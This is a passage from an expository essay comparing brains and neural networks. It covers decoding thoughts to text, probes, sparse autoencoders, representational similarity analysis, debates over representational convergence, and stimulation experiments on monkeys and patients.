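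He then turned the predicted numbers for a new video into words. The search started from a meaningless placeholder. In each round, a second language model suggested words to add or replace, and the procedure kept the versions whose numbers best matched those predicted from the brain. After 100 rounds, the result was usually a coherent description of the scene. When Horikawa used these descriptions to pick the right video from 100 candidates, he succeeded about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. For videos that people were only recalling, he succeeded nearly 40% of the time in the best participants. Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference.

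The language models could not have identified the video by themselves, because their only information about which video the person had seen came from the brain recordings. They contributed more to the wording. When Horikawa replaced the model that suggested words with an untrained one, the results were much worse.

Horikawa also tested whether the order of the words came from the brain, since "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" contain the same words. The original descriptions matched the brain-derived numbers better than shuffled versions did, but the search had chosen the originals for that match. Better evidence is that shuffling also made it harder to pick out the right video's human captions from those of other videos, even when he used the most fluent of the shuffled versions.

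In another check, he trained the decoders on captions with shuffled words, and the output became incoherent. The second language model therefore doesn't impose good grammar on whatever it receives. But the brain recordings were the same, so the structure of the sentences depends partly on the captions used in training.

Horikawa acknowledges that the method might favour typical scenes. If the decoder detected a man, a dog and a bite, the rest of the procedure might produce the usual "a dog bites a man", and he had no videos of men biting dogs to test this. He describes the method as an "interpretive interface" rather than a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind. His participants were native Japanese speakers and the sentences were in English, which is a good reason not to treat the output as a transcript. We can learn something about the content of a thought from a decoded sentence,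 but we can't infer that the thought had the format of a sentence.

Another system shows why such checks are necessary. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026) connected brain scans to a small Llama language model, and the system ranked the correct text first among 100 options 42.86% of the time. It did almost as well when they replaced the scans with zeros. The system was making hardly any use of the brain data, and without this control they might have reported it as a successful brain decoder.

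At least one recent system passes this kind of test. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) describes a method that extracts key words from electrical activity on the scalp, then uses a language model to build a sentence around them. Its control analyses indicate that the improvement comes from the brain-derived words and their order, not from the language model alone.

*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) uses magnetic recordings and makes the language model's influence explicit. Its decoder scores possible words by adding the evidence from the brain to λ times the language model's score. The researchers choose the weight λ using a separate set of sentences. As they combined more recordings, the best value of λ fell and then levelled off, because with better evidence from the brain the decoder relied less on guesses about what a hospital patient was likely to say. The researchers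 also shuffled the brain-derived signals before decoding, so that each sentence was paired with the wrong ones. If a decoder does much better with the right signals than with shuffled ones, it must be using information about the particular sentence.

### What a probe learns by itself

Researchers who study networks have a similar problem with probes. A powerful probe might learn to perform a task itself, using activations that only identify the input. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. Suppose a probe can predict each word's part of speech from a model's activations. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be type 7 and "run" type 3, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels.

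The model can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word gets which label. If the probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its success with parts of speech would be weak evidence of how the model organises grammar. If it scored only 70% on random labels, we would have better reason to think that the activations made parts of speech easy to read.

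Choosing a decoder involves a trade-off for brains as well as networks. Pohl and colleagues note that a complex decoder gives a better estimate of how much information is present. But researchers who want to know what the next neuron or layer could read often use only weighted sums, because one neuron could plausibly calculate those. Even a simple probe with a good control score shows only that later layers could easily use the information, not that they do.

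### Features that researchers didn't choose

A probe looks for a property that a researcher has thought of in advance. *Sparse autoencoders* are small networks that look for features automatically. They try to rebuild each activation vector h as

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … ,

where b is a constant vector, each e is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and z is how strongly that direction is present. The autoencoder has thousands of directions to choose from but may use only a few for any one input. This is a way to look for combinations like the sum and difference of the two apple cells when nobody knows which combinations matter. Each direction is a "feature". Researchers often have a language model read the passages in which a feature is active and write an explanation, then score the explanation by how well it predicts where else the feature appears.

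A feature can score highly even if the network hasn't learned it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to networks with random weights. In many cases, the features scored about as well as those from trained networks. A random network has learned nothing, but like the retina, it passes on information about its input without interpreting it. "Wolf" and "teapot" therefore produce different vectors, and an autoencoder can find a direction for each.

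Despite this result, a trained network may still have abstract features that a random network lacks, since the difference might not show up in an average score. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the features are and routinely comparing them with those of random networks. Neuroscientists can't make an equivalent comparison, because they can't scramble a person's synapses and scan the same brain again.

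The features may also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same model shared as few as 30% of their features when they started from different random numbers. This is Mace's problem of finding the same vehicle twice, but researchers can repeat the analysis on a network as often as their resources allow.

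Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to be chance. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group almost never did.

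The stable features also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed them from the reconstructed activations and gave the result to GPT-2, its predictions became much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features had only a modest effect. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments, whereas the stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings.

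Even the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided it up differently. Similarly, two surveyors could correctly describe every point in a field with no direction in common, if one measured distances north and east of a post and the other measured north-east and south-east. Where this happens in a network, it may be a mistake to ask which set of features is the real one.

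The number of stable features also depends on how many features researchers let the autoencoder use at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied this setting in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, with three random starting points for each value. They used a model with only 70 million weights.

| Features in use at once | Share of all features that were stable |
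|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

When the autoencoder used 256 features at once, most of its features were rarely or never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. The autoencoders were also given the same text in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

Features with many close neighbours were more likely to reappear across autoencoders. Lim and colleagues had expected features that pointed in an unusual direction to be the most stable, because every autoencoder would have to find them. Autoencoders may learn many related features for important concepts, or having many close neighbours may make a false match more likely. Lim and colleagues found evidence against false matches. The paired features were active on nearly the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation.

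All these stability tests refit the autoencoder to a single trained network, as if a neuroscientist analysed one person's brain recordings 96 times. They can show that the method finds the same directions again, but not that a separately trained network, let alone a person, has them too.

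## Comparing the internal geometry of brains and networks

Probes and decoders test for one property at a time. To compare a network with a brain more generally, researchers need a measure that works even though no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron. The most popular measures compare how the two systems respond to a set of items.

### Two ways to score a match

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, compares the representational geometry of two systems in three steps.

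1. Researchers present the same n items to both systems and record each response as a list of numbers, such as firing rates, scanner readings or activations.
2. Within each system, they calculate the distance between the responses to every pair of items. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 items give 6 distances and 92 items give 4,186.
3. They correlate the two lists of distances. The score is 1 if the lists match perfectly, apart from their scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

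Because researchers measure distances only within each system, they can compare a brain scan with recordings from single cells, or a person with a monkey. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that suitably measured distances capture all the information a weighted sum of the activity could extract, but not what each neuron contributes.

*Linear prediction* is an encoding model that uses a network's activations to predict activity in the brain. For each neuron or point in a scan, researchers look for weights that make

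r ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ,

where r is the brain's response to an item and each a is the activation of one unit. They fit the weights on some items and test the predictions on others.

The two methods can disagree because RSA uses all the activations as they are, whereas linear prediction can ignore some of them. Suppose a brain region responds with 1 to living things and 0 to everything else, and we test it with pictures of a dog, a wolf, a car and a van. A network has two units, and the first responds exactly as the brain region does. The second responds to bright backgrounds, with an activation of 5 for the wolf and the van, which are in snow, and 0 for the dog and the car.

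| Pair | Distance in the brain region | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0 | 5 |
| Car and van | 0 | 5 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf and van | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and van | 1 | 5.1 |
| Wolf and car | 1 | 5.1 |

With a weight of 1 on the first unit and 0 on the second, linear prediction is perfect, so the network contains the information that the brain region responds to. But the correlation between the two columns of distances is −0.48, because the background affects the network's distances far more than the difference between animals and vehicles does.

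In real comparisons, the measures seldom disagree this much. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) notes that linear prediction usually gives higher scores than RSA, as expected, because it can adjust its weights. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), the two methods' scores for a collection of models correlated at 0.73. In a study of how people perceive scenes, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), RSA and another measure of geometry correlated at 0.91 across brain areas. The choice of measure can therefore change which of two similar models looks more like the brain, even when the measures broadly agree.

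### Alive or furry

A perfect score can also mislead, because systems that respond to different properties can produce it. The brain region that responds to living things could be compared with a network whose single unit responds with 1 to anything furry. Both systems respond with 1 to the dog and the wolf and 0 to the car and the van. In both, the distance is 0 between the two animals, 0 between the two vehicles, and 1 between any animal and any vehicle. The RSA score is 1, and linear prediction is also perfect.

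We can't separate the two properties with these four items, because the living ones are all furry and the others are neither alive nor furry. If we add a tree, which is alive but not furry, there are ten distances instead of six, and the RSA score drops to 0.17. Also adding a teddy bear, which is furry but not alive, lowers the score to −0.11, even though neither system has changed.

*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* traces RSA to a dispute among philosophers about this problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland wanted to compare two people's concepts by their positions in a space of possible brain states. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons, so there is no common space. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered with a method that compared only relative positions, and RSA is a later development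 of that method. Fodor and Lepore were not satisfied. One person might think of a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog would have the same position in both spaces, but the two people would think of it quite differently.

Some researchers reply that a concept's content consists entirely of its relations to other concepts. On this view, called *holism*, two systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition. But a holist still has to say which items to include in the comparison. The alive system and the furry system have the same geometry for four items but different geometries for six, and nobody can test every possible item.

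### A network that looks for one pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this problem the "mimic effect". They first produced it with two formulas, one based on the distance between two points and the other on the angle between them as seen from a fixed origin. The formulas gave highly correlated geometries for one set of points but not for another.

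Next, they trained one copy of the image classifier VGG-16 normally on photographs in ten categories, such as ships and dogs. For other copies, they added a single coloured pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category. These copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel. They classified the photographs perfectly with it and did little better than chance without it.

In one version, Dujmović and colleagues positioned the pixel so that categories close together in the normal network's geometry also had pixels close together in the picture. A computer search adjusted the positions until the two sets of distances correlated at more than 0.90. On photographs that contained the pixel, the RSA score between the pixel-reading network and the normal one was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel's positions were unrelated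 to the normal network's geometry, and it was low for every pixel-reading network when the photographs had no pixel.

Dujmović and colleagues applied the same method to existing recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures of things such as boats, chairs and faces. They added a small white patch to each picture and arranged the patches to match the geometry of the monkeys' responses. A network that had learned to rely only on the patch matched that geometry about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs, with no significant difference (p = 0.38). The first network was responding to patches that weren't in the pictures the monkeys saw.

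This was a contrived case, since the researchers used the monkeys' data to decide where the patches should go. In their last study, they therefore arranged pixels without looking at brain data. They put the pixels for living things close together, with faces and bodies in separate groups, and put the pixels for lifeless things elsewhere. The pixel-reading networks again matched the geometry of human inferotemporal cortex as well as normally trained networks did (p = 0.65). They scored significantly lower when each category's pixel was in a random place.

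A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two scores are equal, but it matters more here that such a network scored highly at all. Many properties of real photographs could have the same effect as the pixel. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships in colour, texture and shape, so a network that relied on texture could have much the same geometry as a brain that relied on shape.

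Dujmović and colleagues describe the resulting error as "not just possible but also probable", but their evidence doesn't show that it is probable. They showed what a suitable confound would do, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether one explains any published result. In an earlier version of the paper, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022), they say that RSA is still useful for rejecting models. A correct model of the brain has to reproduce the brain's geometry, so a low score is stronger evidence against a model than a high score is for it.

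### What high scores show about vision

In 2015, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of RSA, concluded that networks trained to recognise objects learn internal representations "highly similar" to those in the inferotemporal cortex of humans and monkeys. In *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the same networks' failure to account for most psychological findings about vision. For instance, people recognise objects mainly by shape, while these networks often rely on texture.

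Linear prediction is also disputed. Brain-Score, a public ranking, scores networks on how well they predict activity in monkeys' visual areas, and its compilers present this as evidence about how well networks model object recognition. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used recordings made while objects appeared in random poses on random backgrounds, so they could separate the influence of the objects from that of the backgrounds. They found that a good proportion of the networks' predictive success came from the backgrounds.

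In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) reply that a good model should do this. The inferotemporal cortex responds to other properties of a picture as well as the object's category, so a network that predicts those responses models the brain correctly. They argue that Malhotra and Bowers would have seen this if they had first checked how well one monkey's neural activity predicts another's, and how much of that prediction backgrounds also explain.

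This answers the charge that the networks succeed by cheating. But it also partly supports Bowers, because if much of the score comes from backgrounds, a high score isn't specifically evidence that a network recognises objects as monkeys do. The ranking would have to report the contributions of objects and backgrounds separately.

The scores may also be too generous to distinguish between models. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that all nine networks it tested predicted human inferotemporal cortex well once researchers had trained them and reweighted their features to fit the brain data. Defenders can say that any good solution to object recognition ends up with similar features. Critics can say that nine different networks can't all be accurate models of the same brain area, so the measure must be missing the differences between them.

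Simulations can test the critics' suspicion because the right answer is known. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) did this with odd-one-out choices instead of brain activity. The researchers had one network generate the choices, fitted a set of candidate networks to them, and checked whether the best-fitting candidate was the network that had generated them. Even with millions of choices, it was the right network less than 80% of the time, because flexible fitting helped the wrong networks as well as the right one. We expect the same difficulty with brain recordings, which are noisier and much scarcer.

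Neither side denies that the networks' activations carry information that is also in the visual cortex. They disagree about how much more we can infer from the scores, and better experiments could help to settle that. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing systems on many sets of pictures, including "controversial" ones designed to make rival models respond differently. For example, pictures of a tree and a teddy bear would distinguish the alive system from the furry one.

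### Do large networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Such convergence among unrelated networks might suggest that there is one best way to represent the world, which brains could have found too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but says that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging towards.

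Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language models, then measured how similarly the two kinds of network arranged the same items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of networks. They argue that two features of the method make larger networks look more alike than they are.

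The number of units in two systems affects how similar their geometry appears. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of this similarity, gives positive scores even to unrelated systems. If two networks each have d units that produce only random noise, their average score on n items is roughly d/(n + d). That is 0.5 with as many units as items, and 0.89 with eight times as many. The effect is smaller for real activations because they vary in fewer directions than pure noise, but it still grows with the size of the network.

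The second is the number of layers. Researchers don't know in advance which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. A real score s then became (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it was below the threshold. If τ is 0.4, a real score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

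After this correction, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, which would be about 1% by chance. As language models improve, the items' nearest neighbours increasingly match those in vision networks, but the distances between items do not. Two networks might both have wolf as dog's nearest neighbour, while teapot is twice as far from dog in one as in the other. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*.

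It may be too early to give up the stronger claim of global convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove a trend by itself, so the loss of the trend doesn't rule out global convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

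The hypothesis also needs a more exact statement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess it without saying when two representations count as the same. If they count as the same whenever a linear transformation turns one into the other, convergence is almost guaranteed for a network with more units than there are items, because such a transformation nearly always exists. If every distance must match exactly, networks of different sizes will almost never converge.

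*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) links the problem to the disjunction problem in philosophy. It argues that without an account of what determines a representation's content, we may mistake spurious correlations for a shared picture of reality. Shuffling the captions rules out only chance correlations. The match between the alive system and the furry system is not due to chance, so it would pass the shuffling test if the test included enough animals and vehicles and nothing like a tree or a teddy bear.

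Even if networks converge, brains may not converge with them. Feather and colleagues point out that the best code for a system depends on its physical constraints, which are very different for brains and computers. They consider it an open question which of the brain's constraints shape its representations.

### Language models and simple confounds

Researchers have also used language models to predict people's brain activity as they listen to stories or read sentences. These predictions are better than chance, but a model could succeed for uninteresting reasons. Brain activity changes when a speaker talks faster or more loudly, and the model's activations may carry information about the pace of the words. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) cites recent findings that sound and word rate account for a substantial part of the predictive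 success of speech and language models.

The paper handles this with *variance partitioning*. Suppose simple features such as loudness and word rate explain 20% of the variation at one location in the brain, the language model explains 25%, and the two together explain 27%. Only 7 of the model's 25 percentage points belong to it alone. The other 18 could come from either source, so we can't credit the model with all 25 or assume that it contributes only 7.

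*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) applied a stricter set of tests. It compared language models with simple baselines, checked whether their success varied across the brain in a similar way to one brain's success at predicting another, and measured the results against how well brains predict each other. None of the models passed in the data it analysed, and the controls explained every apparent match. The tests did detect signals taken from real brains and deliberately planted signals, so it was possible to pass them.

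Other controls are more favourable to the models. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models trained on text with similar models trained on protein sequences. The protein models had brain scores of 0.03 or less, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. The text models' success therefore doesn't come only from their design or from the task of filling in missing symbols. But a model trained only on proteins may not represent even simple properties of English, so we can't tell from this comparison which properties of language matter.

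*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses controls that are closer to language. The researchers trained 25 small models of the same design on five bodies of text and compared them with models that had random weights. Three of the bodies of text contained the same computer programs written in different forms. The researchers attribute the brain-like geometry to training on natural language. They also repeated RSA after removing the few directions along which activations varied most, because a high score can depend on those alone.

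In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained one model to become worse at predicting brain activity and another to keep this ability. The first model also became worse at language. This suggests that the features that predict brain activity overlap with those the model needs for language, which would be surprising if the predictive features were only about the pace of speech. It doesn't show that people use those features in the same way, because any brain region involved in language must respond to some of the properties that a language model also has to track.

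Learning a human language makes a network better at predicting brain activity, but researchers haven't shown how much of the improvement reflects grammar and meaning. Claims based on raw prediction scores, without controls for simple features, are probably too strong.

### Comparing people with one another

Two people's brains don't match perfectly, so it is more informative to compare a network's score against a person's brain with the typical score between two people than with a perfect 1. If two people typically score 0.50 with each other, a network that scores 0.45 with a person is at 90% of that level.

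Feather and colleagues propose this human baseline as the standard for brain models. They call it the "NeuroAI Turing Test", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. Researchers choose a measure of distance M and calculate two sets of results:

- the distance M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) between every two people i and j,
- the distance M(X_m, Xᵢ) between the model m and every person i.

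With ten people, there are 45 distances between pairs of people and 10 between the model and each person. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Researchers must first correct for noise, because a person's brain responds slightly differently each time they see the same picture. The full test also requires the model's behaviour to be indistinguishable from a person's, by the same standard.

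Networks already predict some brain responses almost as well as one brain predicts another. Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90% of the agreement between macaques for responses in the inferotemporal cortex, and about 90% of the agreement between people for brain scans taken while viewing natural scenes. The figure for mouse visual cortex is nearly as high. However, the best models fall far short in part of the macaque frontal cortex, and they also fall short of the agreement between people for responses to sounds. Papers that report such scores often leave the agreement between brains to a supplement, which makes networks look further from matching it than they are.

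This criterion removes one double standard by not requiring a network to resemble a person more closely than other people do. It also prevents the opposite mistake of judging networks too leniently, which can happen when researchers compare them with brain activity averaged across many people. An average contains less noise than any individual's data, so a network can match it better than a typical person matches another person.

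As a statistical test, however, it is easier to pass with few participants, because it will then miss all but the largest differences. The macaque recordings that Dujmović and colleagues used came from two animals, which form only one pair. A safer approach would be to decide in advance how large a difference matters and require enough data to rule out a difference of that size.

The standard is also lower where people vary more. If two people's brains hardly resemble each other in a region, a network can match them as well as they match each other without being much like either. This could easily happen with concepts, since people group animals such as penguins in several different ways. Feather and colleagues accept that people may use different strategies for complex tasks, and suggest that researchers could then look for what those people have in common.

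A network that passed would be no more unusual than another person, on those items and by that measure. This would be a substantial finding about geometry and would rule out many models, but a different choice of items or measure would be a different test. The patch-reading network had much the same geometry as the monkeys' visual cortex, so it could do as well as an ordinary network on the internal half of the test. It would fail the behavioural half if someone removed the patches, which is a good reason to require both halves.

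Passing would reveal less about format. In the example of the two apple cells, ripeness and colour each change both cells' rates by 4 spikes a second. A pair of specialised cells, one that adds about 5.7 spikes a second for ripeness and one that adds the same for redness, would produce exactly the same distances between apples. RSA would therefore rate the two pairs as a perfect match, and linear prediction could derive either pair's responses from the other's. Feather and colleagues recommend using the strictest measure that suits the question, and a measure that compared individual cells would detect this difference. A measure that could distinguish a map from a list of coordinates would be harder to devise, since both preserve the same distances.

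A close match also wouldn't show how either system uses its representations. A layer of a network could match a person's visual cortex as closely as another person's does, even if later layers used little of what that layer and the cortex have in common.

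## Changing an internal state and watching what follows

Researchers can test whether a system uses an internal state by changing that state and seeing what happens. Suppose a cell fires when someone sees a ripe apple, and the person then eats the apple. The firing may have led to the eating, or the sight of the apple may have caused both separately. If an experimenter makes the cell fire while the person looks at an unripe apple, and the person now judges it ripe, the apple can't explain the new judgment, because it hasn't changed. An experiment that changes an internal state while keeping the input fixed is called an *intervention*.

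Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, describe information that the brain apparently carries but doesn't use. Cells in the visual cortex respond consistently to the offset between the two eyes' images even when light and dark are reversed in one image, although nobody sees coherent depth in such a pair.

### Moving dots

Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, passed a weak current through motion-sensitive cells in monkeys. Most cells in area MT respond best to one direction of motion, and neighbouring cells tend to share that direction, so a fine electrode can activate a small group of similarly tuned cells.

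*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the task, in which a monkey watched a cloud of dots for a second or two. Some of the dots moved together, while the rest appeared at random. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction of motion. On half the trials, the researchers stimulated the cells with 10 microamperes for as long as the dots were visible.

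On those trials, the monkeys chose the cells' preferred direction more often, whether the motion was easy or hard to judge, even though they earned a drink only for reporting the dots' real direction. According to Cicmil and Krug, the bias disappeared when the researchers moved the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre or raised the current to 80 microamperes. The higher current made the monkeys worse at the task in general, perhaps because it reached cells with other preferences.

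In an earlier experiment, Newsome and colleagues had destroyed a few square millimetres of MT with a toxin. Afterwards, a monkey needed a motion signal three to eight times as strong in the affected part of its visual field, but could judge contrast there as well as before. This showed that the monkey relied on MT to judge motion, but MT might only have kept another brain area active. In that case, the extra firing caused by stimulation should not have favoured one direction. Because it did, the stimulation experiment showed that MT contributed information about direction.

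Some of the information in MT fails this test. Its cells also respond to depth, and some are sensitive enough to account for how well monkeys judge very small differences in depth. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which stimulating these cells changed monkeys' judgements of large differences but not of small ones. A decoder might read both kinds of difference from the same cells, but the monkeys seemed to use the cells only to judge large ones.

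### Distorted faces

People can also describe what they see during brain stimulation. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) stimulated face-responsive sites in a patient with electrodes on the surface of the right temporal lobe. Faces looked distorted to the patient, but they looked normal when the researchers only pretended to stimulate or stimulated a nearby pair of electrodes that did not respond selectively to faces.

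Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, studied eight patients with 357 electrodes between them over the temporal cortex. About a tenth of the sites responded more to faces than to other pictures, but only stimulation towards the back of the fusiform gyrus seemed to affect how faces looked. Stimulating a site that responds selectively to faces may therefore not change what a person sees.

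Other results are less consistent. Cicmil and Krug mention one study in which stimulation at two-thirds of face-selective sites either produced face-related hallucinations or stopped patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulation over the fusiform face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, 2014) also reports different effects on the two sides of the brain.

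These experiments are rare because it would be unethical to open a healthy volunteer's skull. Most participants have epilepsy, and surgeons have implanted electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures start. The surgeons choose the locations for medical reasons, and researchers have only the time that treatment allows, so they can seldom run the hundreds of controlled trials that a monkey completes. A brain with epilepsy may also respond differently from a healthy one.

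The stimulation is also coarse. *Multi-modal Mapping of the Face Selective Ventral Temporal Cortex* describes a procedure in which researchers passed 3 to 10 milliamperes between neighbouring electrodes on the brain's surface for several seconds while the patient looked at faces. That is 300 to 1,000 times the current that biased the monkeys' judgements. Surface electrodes need more current than electrodes inside the tissue, and they give much less control over which cells respond.

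Electrical stimulation may affect brain activity well beyond the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that, in one patient, stimulating a face-selective region reduced face-selective activity in distant regions, including some in the other half of the brain. If a face then looks wrong, the cause may lie in any of these regions.

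When stimulation makes a face look distorted, the distortion also does not show whether the affected state represents that a face is present or whose face it is. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* mentions a few patients who, during stimulation, suddenly could not recognise whose face they were looking at. Such failures would help to distinguish the two possibilities, but researchers have rarely measured them with objective tests.

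### Replacing and shifting activations

In a network, researchers can change exactly the activations they choose, run the same input again and compare the outputs. One way to do this is to add numbers to the activations. In the earlier example with three units, adding (−0.8, −0.8, 0.8) to the activations for the dog, (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), gives those for the teapot, and the later layers should respond as if the picture showed a teapot. Lindsey used the same kind of addition to plant concepts in Claude.

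Researchers can also replace a network's activations with those from another input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a three-layer network that received two pairs of items, each item consisting of four numbers. The network had to distinguish inputs where the items matched in both pairs or in neither from inputs where they matched in only one. It was right more than 99% of the time.

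One hypothesis is that the network first computes whether the left pair matches and then uses that result. To test this, the researchers run the network on an input in which both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". They then replace the part of the activations that supposedly represents "the left pair matches" with the same part from an input whose left pair doesn't match. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to "no", even though the network still receives the original input.

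The relevant information may be spread across many units, so Sutter and colleagues looked for a rotation of the activation space that would put it into a few coordinates. They then replaced those coordinates and rotated back. They scored each hypothesis by how often the network gave the predicted answer on new swaps. With rotations, the left-pair hypothesis scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers. A rival hypothesis, that the network keeps a copy of the first item, scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

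### Four conditions for a representation

Interventions show what a state does, but we still need a reason to call the state a representation. Yetman proposes that a system's internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- *Information*: the state carries information about the feature, so their mutual information is greater than zero.
- *Exploitability*: the system can use this information to guide behaviour related to the feature.
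- *Behaviour*: using the information enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, which means that small changes in circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
- *Role*: the state is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

Without the last condition, almost everything would count as a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but that information doesn't affect how the map's owner walks around the city, so for that owner the map doesn't represent the ink.

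Yetman regards the four conditions as sufficient together but doesn't say whether each is necessary. Many philosophers require the ability to misrepresent, but Yetman leaves it out on the grounds that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A driver who stays on the highways will do just as well with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A flawed map can therefore be useful, but it doesn't follow that something could be a map without being able to be wrong.

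These conditions may not exclude the muscle sensors in the stretch reflex, which also passed Pohl and colleagues' tests. Yetman contrasts representations with reflexes, so he must interpret "robust" strictly to exclude the sensors. But he also says that a behaviour's robustness depends on the task and the environment, so nobody can set a universal threshold.

### Could it all be a lookup table?

Yetman's opponents think a language model might work like a *lookup table*, which stores a list of inputs with an output for each. For example, the usual multiplication table gives 12 × 12 but not 13 × 12, whereas someone who can multiply can work out both. If a model only retrieved stored patterns, it would not need to represent numbers, colours or anything else.

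A lookup table should fail on inputs unlike those it has stored. Yetman cites a test of the Othello network in which researchers removed a quarter of the possible lines of play from the training data. When they tested the network on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, although many of the positions had not appeared in training.

He also cites a test in which a language model saw 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the whole arrangement, so every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model was very unlikely to have memorised these pairs, yet it scored 36%.

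A more flexible table might also handle new inputs. Suppose a translation program stores "kitten" under the letter pairs it contains. Given the new word "kitty", it matches three of the pairs and returns the French for "kitten". Yetman replies that such a program compares words with stored representations of their features, so it is an example of his view rather than an alternative to it. This is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds. Someone who calls language models lookup tables could accept that the program represents letter pairs and still deny that language models represent kittens.

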